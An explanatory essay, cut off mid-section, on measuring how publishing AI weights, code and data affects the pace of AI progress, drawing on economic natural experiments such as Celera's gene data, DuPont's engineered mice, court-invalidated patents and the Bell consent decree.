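# Measuring how openness of code and weights changes the pace of AI progress

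## What gets released, and what "the pace of AI progress" can mean

Openness in artificial intelligence is the practice of publishing some or all of the parts of an AI model so that people outside the organisation that built it can use the model, change it or make another like it. The least open developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access through a website or programming interface, while the most open publish everything, including the text used to train the model. Most releases described as open fall somewhere in between.

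Many researchers and companies think openness speeds up AI progress, because people who can see and reuse one another's work spend less effort repeating it. Others think it may slow progress, since a company that gives away an expensive model may struggle to pay for the next one. They disagree partly because the relevant facts are hard to measure, and partly because "progress" can refer to improvements in the best model, to how quickly everyone else catches up with it, or to what people do with the models they have.

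### The parts of a model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. It turns text, images or sound into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces an output. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the errors. The trained weights hold what the model has learned.

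Anyone who has a model's weights and knows its architecture (the layout of the layers that the weights fit into) can run the model. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, is helpful but not necessary. *AI Openness* (OECD, 2025) points out that outsiders can write their own or have a chatbot write it. Outsiders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, and study its internal workings. They cannot recreate it from scratch, because the weights do not reveal the training data and settings.

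Training code is the program that turns data into weights. An outsider who has only the code has no trained model to run. Developers sometimes publish the code and withhold the weights, and the OECD notes that anyone with enough computing power and data could then train an equivalent model. Few people have enough of either to train an advanced model.

Outsiders can search the training data for private information, copyrighted books or test questions that slipped in, and they can train other models on it. Data becomes more useful in combination with the other parts. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, described work on its Olmo 3 model by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. A late stage of training, in which Olmo 3 learned from pairs of better and worse answers, had made it more capable in general but also more willing to comply with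 harmful requests. Because Ai2 publishes the pairs, Goodfire could trace part of the increase in harmful compliance to particular pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request, and then test targeted changes to the data. Someone with only the finished weights could have measured the unwanted behaviour but would have had to guess at its source.

Published methods are ideas released without an artifact such as code or weights. In 2022 the British laboratory DeepMind kept its language model Chinchilla private but published a finding from training it, that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Rivals could use that finding without access to Chinchilla. A method costs almost nothing to copy, but using it in a leading model still takes the budget to train one.

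### Open-weight and open-source models

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, usually without the training data or the full training code. An *open-source* model comes with weights, code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild it. Companies often use "open source" for both, but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the definition of open-source software since the 1990s, reserves the term for the second kind. Its definition for AI requires developers to let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The data may stay private where the developer cannot legally share it.

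Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current open-weight example. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the company posted the weights in early November on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion of which are active at a time. Anyone may download them, but few people can do much with them at home, because they take up 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed to half a byte each.

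The five small language models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) are an example of an open-source release. Ai2 published the weights, the training data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints, which are snapshots of the models partway through training. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, and training the largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines, so a well-funded university group could rebuild them. The largest has roughly a thousandth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

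That difference in size is fairly typical. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the OSI requires. News about a powerful new "open" model is nearly always about an open-weight one. Evidence about open-weight models may not apply if leading developers also published their data and code.

### A short history of open releases

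Researchers routinely shared weights in the 2010s. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the history back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, but withheld the full version, citing risks that included automated spam. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full weights in November. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access over the internet. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, an arrangement known as gating. On 3 March someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them without applying. DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known abroad, published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and of R1, a model that reasons at length before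 it answers, in January 2025. A week after R1 came out, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value.

By 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. That July the White House suggested banning American companies from using them, and more than two hundred companies signed a letter against such restrictions. According to Mozilla, Washington debated the ban and decided against it. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo first among American ones. Both ranked below Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2.

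### Three outcomes that a release can change

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and the *pace of the frontier* is how fast that maximum rises, whoever raises it. Outsiders measure it with average test scores and see only the models that companies have put on sale. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

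The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Raschka counts the days from when a closed model on the market first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public, which was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag can shrink without anyone moving faster, for example if the leading companies stall for three months while everyone else keeps working.

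*Downstream applications* are products, services and studies that use a model without advancing the frontier. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. The model helps the farmers, but frontier laboratories learn nothing from it and it doesn't narrow the gap between open and closed models.

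A single release can move any of the three and leave the other two alone. The figures here are invented.

| Release | Frontier gain per month | Lag of the best open-weight model | New products that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 6 months | 1,000 |
| A training method that leading companies adopt | 12 points | 6 months | 1,000 |
| Weights of a very large, strong model that few can run | 10 points | 3 months | 1,000 |
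| Weights of a small, cheap model that runs on a phone | 10 points | 6 months | 1,500 |

Real releases will usually mix these effects, but neither 500 extra products nor a shorter lag proves that the frontier sped up. If a company loses sales to a free rival and cuts its research budget, frontier progress could even slow while the lag shortens and the number of products grows.

### A jump or a faster climb

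Any of the three outcomes can change once or keep changing. Economists who study growth distinguish a *level effect*, a one-time jump after which growth continues at its old rate, from a *growth effect*, a lasting change in the growth rate.

Let *F*(*t*) be the frontier's position *t* months after some date if a certain release had never happened. If the release saves the leading developers three months of work once, the frontier follows *F*(*t* + 3), so every later milestone arrives three months early. If the release instead makes research 10% faster permanently, the frontier follows *F*(1.1*t*). It is then 1.2 months ahead of where it would have been after one year, three months ahead after thirty months, and six months ahead after five years.

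So for the first two and a half years the growth effect looks smaller than the jump, and after that it is larger by a margin that grows without limit. Most studies of AI releases cover a year or two at most. Such a short study can also make a burst of activity look like a lasting change. If many people try out a new model, produce a run of papers, and then return to their former rate of work, only a level effect remains.

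### What would have happened anyway

Claiming that a release sped something up means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The second scenario is the *counterfactual*, and no one can observe it. For example, other companies released many reasoning models in the months after DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025. But OpenAI had already released its own reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Raschka places R1 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release. Competitors already knew that such a model was possible and were working on their own. The dates alone cannot show how many of the later models depended on R1's weights, how many depended on the accompanying paper, and how many would have appeared anyway. Researchers also cannot withdraw the release to see what changes, because developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, as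 Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*.

Developers make the problem worse by choosing which models to open. If they tend to open models they expect outsiders to build on, open models will attract more follow-on work than closed ones even if openness itself has no effect. If they tend to open models that have already fallen behind, a raw comparison will make openness look less useful than it is.

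The cleanest solution would be a lottery that decided which models became public, but no company will agree to one. The next best option is a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that opens or closes access in some cases but not in comparable others. The LLaMA leak comes close, since Meta did not choose the date or intend to give everyone access. However, many researchers already had the weights, and there is no obvious comparable model that stayed closed.

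Where comparable cases do exist, the usual method is *difference-in-differences*. Researchers measure both groups before and after the event, then subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Here is an invented case, counting the papers per year that build on two sets of models:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models whose weights became public | 40 | 70 | +30 |
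| Similar models that stayed closed | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Difference between the changes | | | **+15** |

A simple before-and-after count would give openness an effect of 30 papers, but that includes growth across the whole field. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 25, but that includes the 10-paper lead the opened models had at the start. The subtraction removes both and leaves an effect of 15 papers.

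That estimate of 15 is right only if, without the release, the opened models would have gained as many papers as the closed ones did. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. Researchers can plot both groups over several earlier years, and if the two moved together, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven. If developers opened the models whose following was about to grow quickly, and these would have gained 25 papers anyway, the true effect is 5.

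The effect also depends on whether growth is measured in papers or as a percentage. The closed group grew by 15 papers, or 50%. If the opened group had also grown by 50%, it would have reached 60 papers, making the effect 10.

The method also gives a wrong estimate when the release affects the comparison group. Suppose five of the 70 papers came from people who would otherwise have worked with a closed model. Without the release, the closed group would have reached 50 papers and, assuming parallel trends, the opened group 60, for a total of 110. The actual total is 115, so the release added five papers, but the method estimates that it added fifteen.

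A model's announcement and the release of its weights can fall on different dates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was immediately available through the company's paid service and promised the weights by 4 November, twelve days after the launch. Anything people built with the model in those twelve days was due to its quality, not its openness. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after they announce a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. The longer American delays give researchers a better chance to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of its open weights.

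All of this works best for papers, products or companies, because there are many of them and some can serve as a comparison for others. There is only one AI frontier, and every leading laboratory can download weights the day they appear on Hugging Face, so researchers have no unaffected laboratory to compare with the rest. Economists studying whether openness speeds up discovery itself have mostly used older cases outside AI, in which a contract, a court or a government closed off some knowledge and left similar knowledge open.

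## What happened when scientific materials and results were opened or closed

Most research starts with something other people produced, such as a gene sequence, a strain of laboratory mouse or a set of measurements. When these are expensive or hard to get, fewer people can build on them. To measure this effect, economists have looked for natural experiments in which a material, a dataset or a collection of journals suddenly became easier or harder to obtain.

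### Why the cost of access matters

In an invented example, a laboratory must pay $10,000 to use a material. A group that already works with it has an idea with an 80% chance of a result worth $50,000. That idea is worth $40,000 on average, so the group pays. A newcomer's unusual idea has a 10% chance of the same result, so it is worth $5,000 on average and the newcomer gives up. If the fee falls to $1,000, both go ahead. The $10,000 fee barely affected the established work, but it stopped the newcomer's less likely idea. It would also have stopped anyone who didn't have $10,000, however good their idea.

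*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) includes a small model of how openness affects the value of university research. Let Π be the value of a line of research if its next step succeeds, *p* the chance that a scientist who attempts the step succeeds, and *w* her wage. University scientists choose their own problems, so she attempts this step only with probability α. The expected value of the line is α*p*Π − *w*. If other scientists can learn about the line and obtain its materials, one of them attempts the step with probability φ when she does not, which raises the expected value to [α + (1 − α)φ]*p*Π − *w*. With α = 0.5, *p* = 0.4, Π = 100 and *w* = 10, the line is worth 10 without outsiders and 18 if φ is 0.4.

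All of that gain comes from people who were not working on the line of research before, so the model predicts more research, more newcomers and more varied research. The same paper allows that openness can also discourage whoever has to do the first step, because later researchers take more of the reward.

Access also lets people check one another's results. Scott Stern, one of the economists behind the mouse study, told MIT News that making materials available lowers the cost of the next generation of results and makes them more precise. That is plausible, but the studies below count papers, citations and products, not errors found.

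### Celera's genes

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began sequencing human DNA in 1990. From 1996, its laboratories had to post each new sequence on an open website within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the whole genome in three years and sell the data. It published an incomplete draft in February 2001 and then stopped sequencing. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had resequenced every gene in Celera's draft and put the sequences in the public domain. For up to two years, 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known, were available only on Celera's terms.

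Celera's terms were fairly mild. Anyone could view the data on its website or order a free DVD, and academics could use the data in non-commercial research and publish their findings. Users could not pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to use it commercially had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the genes would be free by 2003.

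In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) asked whether these restrictions reduced later work on the genes. She had to deal with nearly every problem that a study of AI releases will face, so her study is worth following step by step.

Heidi Williams began by comparing Celera's 1,682 genes with the 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.24 papers on each Celera gene and 2.12 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. If the Celera genes had been studied and used in tests at the same rates as the others, there would have been roughly 1,475 more papers (1,682 × 0.877) and 40 more genes with a test (1,682 × 0.024).

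The two groups were not equally promising, although that calculation assumes they were. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera was more likely to be first to sequence the less promising ones. Williams could see this in the papers that scientists had written about each gene between 1970 and 2000, before anyone sequenced it. She therefore adjusted for those papers, and then for each gene's position in the genome, in case the public project had concentrated on particular chromosomes. The percentages here are relative to the average for all genes.

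| What the comparison adjusts for | Fewer papers per Celera gene, 2001–2009 | Fewer Celera genes with a diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|
| Year of sequencing | 0.88 (40%) | 2.3 points (38%) |
| Also earlier papers on the gene | 0.33 (15%) | 1.4 points (23%) |
| Also position in the genome | 0.26 (12%) | 1.3 points (22%) |

More than 60% of the gap in papers disappeared once she allowed for how interesting the genes already were. A study of AI models that skipped this step could easily report an effect more than twice the true size.

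The adjusted figures are reliable only if earlier papers are a good guide to how promising a gene was. Williams therefore also followed each gene over time, using other genes only to remove changes that affected the whole field in a given year. While Celera held a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year on it, a drop equal to 45% of the average. Output jumped in the first year after the gene became public and stayed at the higher level until the data ended in 2009. She saw no spike followed by a fall, which would have appeared if researchers had simply held finished papers back until the restrictions lapsed.

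Her last test used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier papers did not predict which genes fell into which group, so the timing was about as close to random as anything in this episode. Papers per year on the late group soon caught up, but the stock of knowledge about those genes stayed behind. In each year, the share of late-released genes with at least a tentative link to a disease or other trait was roughly what the early group's share had been the year before. One extra year of restriction therefore set progress back by about a year, and the gap then neither closed nor grew (a level effect). This result is tentative, since the two groups differ clearly in only some of the years.

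Williams summarizes the loss as 20 to 30%. Her individual estimates range from 12% to about 66%, depending on the outcome and the method, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The terms were mild, but they did a lot of damage because they created problems for both academics and companies. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many academics in those years also hoped to commercialise their work, so an exemption for non-commercial research did little to reassure them. Companies had to tell Celera their idea to negotiate a licence, even though Celera was developing gene-based products itself.

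The 20 to 30% gap does not measure the loss to science as a whole, for two reasons. Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes probably worked on other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less than the gap suggests. Williams also takes Celera's existence as given. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera appeared, which many observers attributed to the competition. If Celera brought the whole genome forward by two years, that benefit may have outweighed the harm of restricting 6% of it for two years.

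### Engineered mice

The mouse study shows more clearly who responds when access gets easier. In the 1980s biologists learned to alter the genes of mice, which made the animals much more useful for studying human disease. DuPont controlled the patents on two of the methods. One produces Onco mice, which carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and the other produces Cre-lox mice, which have a gene switched off in a chosen tissue. To use either kind legitimately, a scientist had to report her progress to DuPont every year, limit her sharing of mice with colleagues, and accept DuPont's claim to revenue from any resulting product. The University of Utah held the patent on a third method, called knock-out, and never enforced it.

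DuPont reached agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, over Cre-lox in July 1998 and Onco in July 1999. The Cre-lox agreement, which the NIH has published, allowed free use for non-commercial research. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues* (2016), researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

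Murray and colleagues found the paper that first described each of 2,171 mice and counted the later papers that cited it. Biologists normally cite that paper when they use the mouse, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. The agreements covered 130 of the mice. The rest were knock-out mice or mice with natural mutations, and access to them did not change.

Citations to the affected mice rose 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the early years and 43% later, so this was more than a brief rush to try something new. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited that mouse before rose 38%, while citations by those who had rose 13%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The number of keywords new to a mouse's literature rose 26%, but the number of familiar ones did not rise. Citations in the fifty or so most influential journals rose 41%, so the increase did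 not come only from weak papers.

The two agreements also had different effects, which I think is the most useful finding for AI licensing. Cre-lox mice were hard to get before 1998. After the agreement, citations to them more than doubled in basic-science journals but did not change in applied journals. Onco mice had been available for years through the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier that ignored DuPont's terms, so the Onco agreement mainly removed the threat of a later legal claim. Citations to them rose 57% in applied journals but did not change in basic ones. Getting the material and getting permission to profit from it seem to encourage different kinds of work.

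The study's weak point is the small number of affected mice, only 28 of them Cre-lox. The timing looks sound, since a test in Aghion's lecture slides on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), found that the affected mice were not already gaining on the others before the agreements. After allowing for earlier trends, the immediate jump shrinks to about 15%, then grows by about 5% a year. If scientists switched from knock-out mice to Cre-lox mice, the gap would look larger than the net gain, as with Celera's genes. The published version by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) adds that researchers did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements, as they might have if openness had reduced the reward for creating them.

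### Cell lines, books and satellite images

A biological resource centre stores cell lines, bacteria and similar living materials and sends copies to laboratories on request. A simple citation count would overstate the benefit of these centres, because scientists tend to deposit materials that many people already want. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2006) addressed this problem by studying deposits that often happened for reasons unrelated to the materials themselves. They linked each sample to its associated journal article and compared that article's citations before and after the deposit with citations to other articles.

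They found that the deposited materials were better to begin with, and that depositing them still produced additional citations, more so as the years passed. The benefit of access also kept growing over time for the mice and the gene-trait links. However, some of the extra citations may reflect trust more than access, because a centre both makes a sample easy to obtain and vouches that it is what the label says.

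During the Second World War, the United States government allowed American publishers to reprint German science books without the consent of the German copyright owners, and prices fell. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared citations to the reprinted books with citations to Swiss science books, which the programme did not cover. The reprinted books gained citations, largely from scientists at less affluent institutions. Publishers may have reprinted the books Americans most wanted, whose citations might have grown anyway, so Biasi and Moser also compared citations by authors writing in English, who stood to benefit from the cheaper copies, with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages.

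Data seems to work in much the same way. NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972, and for some years buyers paid high prices for the images and could not share them freely. Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan used about 24,000 papers to study how research changed when the prices fell and the restrictions loosened. Scientists published more and better work with the images. The gains were largest for scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions, and the newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to ask new questions. Computers also became much cheaper over those years, which would have helped the same people, so the result depends on how well the study separates the effect of better access to the images from the effect of cheaper computers.

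### Journals that stopped arriving

Each of these changes made access easier, and well-funded laboratories could often manage without it. The First World War reduced access for everyone, including the best scientists in the world. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the loss partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. There were 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918, and Allied scientists continued to boycott their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

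Some fields suffered more than others. Before the war, 32% of the top research that American biochemists cited came from the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. So Iaria and colleagues used data on 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to compare those in fields that depended on enemy research with those in fields that drew on work from their own country. After 1914, American biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison with biologists. Italian physicists, who relied heavily on enemy research, published about 55% fewer than expected from a comparison with a field that had relied only on Italian work.

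High-quality work also suffered. Scientists who had depended on the other side produced less research that led to a Nobel nomination, and they introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Reliance on the top 1% of papers by citations had more than twice the effect of reliance on the top 3%. The drop in the number of papers was 5 to 15 times as large for scientists of above-average productivity as for the rest, partly because they had published more to begin with.

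Because the war disrupted much more than the post, the three economists controlled for deaths and for fighting in each country, left out chemists (many of whom were working on poison gas), and checked obituaries to see whether the affected scientists had died in greater numbers. The results held. Scientists also went on citing enemy papers from before the war as often as ever, which suggests that they stopped citing new ones because they hadn't seen them, not out of spite. However, fields that depended on enemy research had been gaining on other fields before 1914, so the parallel-trends assumption doesn't quite hold, though if those gains had continued, the true loss would be larger than estimated. Scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries also lost some output, and in the main estimates the difference between their loss and that of scientists who relied on enemy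 research is not statistically firm.

### From genes to model weights

Model weights, like gene sequences, cost almost nothing to copy, so a developer who publishes weights can reach as many people as the Human Genome Project did. It is therefore reasonable to expect some of the same results, especially more newcomers and more varied work, but I would not apply the genome percentages to AI.

The first difficulty is hardware. Anyone with an ordinary computer could read a free gene sequence, and a biologist who received a Cre-lox mouse already had somewhere to keep it. But the machines needed to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro cost far more than most university groups can spend. Cheap books and satellite images most helped people at poorer institutions, who cannot run the largest models. Small models that fit on a laptop are a much better match for the historical cases.

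Weights also go out of date. The genes that Celera sequenced in 2001 are as useful now as they were then, and the gains from opening access to mice and depositing cell lines were still growing years later. A leading open-weight model usually has a stronger successor within months. If a release raises follow-on work by 30% for as long as people use it, it adds the equivalent of 29 months of ordinary work over eight years, but less than two and a half months over eight months. This calculation slightly understates the effect of releasing weights, because AI researchers can publish within weeks of a release and carry their tools over to the next model, and some old models stay in use. Researchers were still studying the inner workings of GPT-2 years after OpenAI released it. Still, a model has much less time to attract follow-on work than a gene does.

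Closing an AI model also restricts researchers less than limiting access to Cre-lox mice did. Before 1998, a biologist without access to one of these mice could not do the experiment. A researcher without a closed model's weights can still query it for a few cents, but she can't retrain it, inspect its internals or keep a copy that the company can't alter or withdraw. Open weights should therefore matter a great deal for research that needs those things and rather little for research that only needs answers. She can also often use another open-weight model of similar ability, whereas nobody can study Huntington's disease using a different gene. If open-weight models can replace one another in this way, the first good one of a given size does far more for research than the tenth.

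The findings on licences may apply to AI better than any of the others. Celera let academics use its data for free, but its terms still put them off. Scientists could already get Onco mice, yet applied work surged once the legal threat over using them was lifted. A developer who publishes weights with vague limits on commercial use will probably put off some of the people it hopes to attract.

It is hard to tell whether these findings apply to the frontier of AI. Williams counted papers and tests for each gene, and Murray and colleagues counted citations for each mouse. Neither measured how fast the best work in a field improved, and a field can publish many more papers without its best result getting any better. Iaria and colleagues came closest by using Nobel nominations, but the scientists they studied mostly lost access to other people's newest findings. The nearest equivalent in AI is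 a published method, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla finding about model size, rather than released weights, which do not reveal how the developer trained the model. A leading laboratory with a stronger model has little use for a rival's weights, but it may badly want to know how the rival trained them.

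## What happened when patents were removed and secrecy was lifted or imposed

Celera protected its gene data with a contract that users had to accept before getting access. Inventors more often rely on a patent or on secrecy. A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from using an invention for a limited period, but the owner has to publish a description of how it works. An inventor who relies on secrecy publishes nothing, but has no claim against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. Over the past century, courts and governments have cancelled patents, forced owners to license them, ordered inventors to keep their work secret and ordered them to publish sooner. Economists have used each of these interventions as a natural experiment.

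### How a patent can block later work or help it

A company that wants to improve a patented battery may need the owner's permission. If the improvement is worth more than it costs to develop, some licence fee leaves both sides better off, so they should reach a deal. On this view, a patent blocks later work only when bargaining fails.

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, include a small model of how that happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement costs 60 to develop and is equally likely to be worth 110 or 80. The developer knows which, but the patent owner doesn't and sets a single take-it-or-leave-it fee. The developer will always pay 20, but will pay 50 only if the improvement is worth 110. The owner asks for 50 because that brings in 25 on average, rather than 20. Half the time, the improvement is worth only 80, so the developer refuses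 the fee and doesn't develop it, even though it would have been worth more than it cost.

Removing the original patent solves that problem, but competition can then discourage companies from developing the improvement. Suppose two companies could develop it and only one can win the patent on it. If both try, each has an even chance of a prize worth at most 110, so its expected return is at most 55, less than the cost of 60. In the model, each company goes ahead with probability 2(*V* − *S*)/*V*, where *V* is the value of the improvement and *S* its cost. This probability is 91% for the more valuable version and 50% for the other. On average, at least one company goes ahead 87% of the time, compared with 50% under the original patent.

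But if the chance of the high value is only 30%, the owner earns more from the low fee, so the improvement always goes ahead under the patent, and only 82% of the time without one.

Bargaining can also break down because a product needs licences from a dozen owners, each of whom sets a fee without regard to the others, until the total is more than the product is worth. Or an owner may not want a deal because the newcomer would compete with its own products. But other inventors can learn from a published patent, and the hope of getting one may be why the first invention exists. Theory alone can't settle which of these effects matters most.

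### Gene patents

Simply comparing patented with unpatented inventions is misleading, as it was with Celera's genes, but in the opposite direction. People patent what they expect to be valuable, so patented inventions could attract plenty of follow-on work even if the patents prevented some of it.

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Sampat and Williams linked the human gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would not isolate the effect of patents. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in failed ones, and then used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications much more readily than others. By both methods,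 gene patents had on average no important effect on later work.

Heidi Williams also wrote the Celera study, which put the loss at 20 to 30%. Both results can be right, because Celera controlled access to the sequences themselves, while a gene patent makes the sequence public. A university laboratory could work on a patented gene without permission, at the risk of a lawsuit that the owner had little reason to bring. Unsuccessful patent applicants had also disclosed their sequences, so the comparison isolates the effect of the right to exclude others and leaves out most of the effect of access. Neither study tests this explanation directly. The average effect of zero for gene patents could also include a few patents that do real harm.

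### Patents that judges struck down

Galasso and Schankerman looked for such patents in the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. A computer program picks three judges at random for each case, and the majority decides whether the patent is valid. One judge voted to strike patents down 24% of the time and another 76%, so whether a patent survives depends partly on which judges are picked. This is close to a lottery over who keeps exclusive rights.

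The two economists collected 1,357 decisions from 1983 to 2008, 39% of which struck down at least part of the patent. For each patent, they counted citations from other owners' patents over the next five years. (Applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has declared them invalid.) They then used the judges' votes in other cases to estimate how likely each panel was to rule against a patent. This estimate served as an *instrumental variable*, which let them use only the variation in outcomes that came from the choice of judges.

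A plain comparison of surviving and invalidated patents shows no difference in later citations. When the comparison is instead based on which judges heard each case, invalidation raises citations by about 50%. The results differ because owners probably fight hardest for the most promising patents, so those that lose in court tend to be ones fewer people wanted to build on. The 50% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 120%. Citations did not change for two years after invalidation, then rose and stayed higher until about the seventh year. This delay makes the estimate more believable, because newcomers need time to develop something, while publicity from the court case would have produced an immediate rise that faded.

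For most patents, invalidation changed nothing that Galasso and Schankerman could detect. The effect varied enormously by field:

| Field | Estimated change in later citations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −3% | No |
| Mechanical | +19% | No |
| Drugs | +26% | No |
| Computers and communications | +178% | Yes |
| Electrical and electronics | +203% | Yes |
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | +320% | Yes |

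Bargaining ought to fail most often in the bottom three fields, where a single product uses many patented parts and the patents belong to many owners. However, the figures in the table come from a formula based on those two features. When Galasso and Schankerman analysed the electronics cases on their own, the estimate was negative and far too noisy to interpret, so the evidence is firmer for computers and medical instruments. For medical instruments, they also found that requests to sell new devices rose after a related patent was invalidated. Clinical trials did not clearly increase after drug patents were invalidated. The large figure in the last row is also easy to reconcile with the gene study, because dropping the biotechnology cases barely changed the estimate.

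Company size mattered even more than field. When a large company lost a patent, small companies cited it about six times as often as they otherwise would have. Nearly all of the increase came from more small companies citing the patent, rather than from the same companies filing more. No other combination of owner size and citing company size showed a clear effect. Large companies can usually offer each other access to their own patents, but a small company with fewer than five patents has little to trade.

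Some of the 50% rise may come from inventors switching from similar patents that still cost money. Citations to the closest substitutes fell by up to 15%, which could explain about a fifth of the rise. The disputed patents were also unusual, since only about one in two thousand American patents reaches this court, and those that do tend to have more room for follow-on work than most. I expect cancelling an ordinary patent to have a much smaller effect.

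### Bell's patents

A 1956 settlement allows a test of opening all of a company's patents, good and bad. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, included AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service; the equipment maker Western Electric; and Bell Labs, whose researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1949 the government sued to break it up. Under the settlement, a consent decree, Bell stayed in one piece but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. This opened 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all those in force in the United States.

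In the working paper *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that other companies' citations to the Bell patents that became free rose 17% in the first five years, or by about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% for large, old companies. Total patenting in the fields where Bell's patents became free rose by 25% compared with technologically similar fields, and it kept rising afterwards.

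None of the extra follow-on work came in telecommunications, the industry the government was trying to open up. Bell's local telephone companies bought more than 90% of their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival with free use of every Bell patent still had almost nobody to sell to. More than half of Bell's patents were mainly used in other industries, where Bell didn't control the customers, and there the free licences did increase follow-on work. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compare Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and reach the same conclusion.

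The settlement made the patents free, but it also assured newcomers outside telecommunications that Bell would never compete with them, and some of the 17% may be due to that assurance. The transistor's history also suggests that more than patents spread. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the American semiconductor industry get started, and he pointed to both Bell's liberal licensing and the people who left Bell Labs to start or join companies elsewhere. Those people took with them knowledge that was not in any patent.

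Bell did less follow-on work on its old patents, but the drop was smaller than the increase elsewhere. Bell was a regulated monopoly whose returns the government controlled, so losing licence fees hurt it less than it would hurt a company that depends on income from its inventions.

### German chemical patents

The United States confiscated German companies' American patents during the First World War without any settlement. According to a Cato Institute research brief, it took 4,706 patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms. Any firm could get a licence on equal terms by paying a royalty.

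In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) examined whether such licensing led American chemists to invent more themselves. They used difference-in-differences on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, comparing fields by how much the licensing had affected them. Invention by Americans rose 20% where licences were available.

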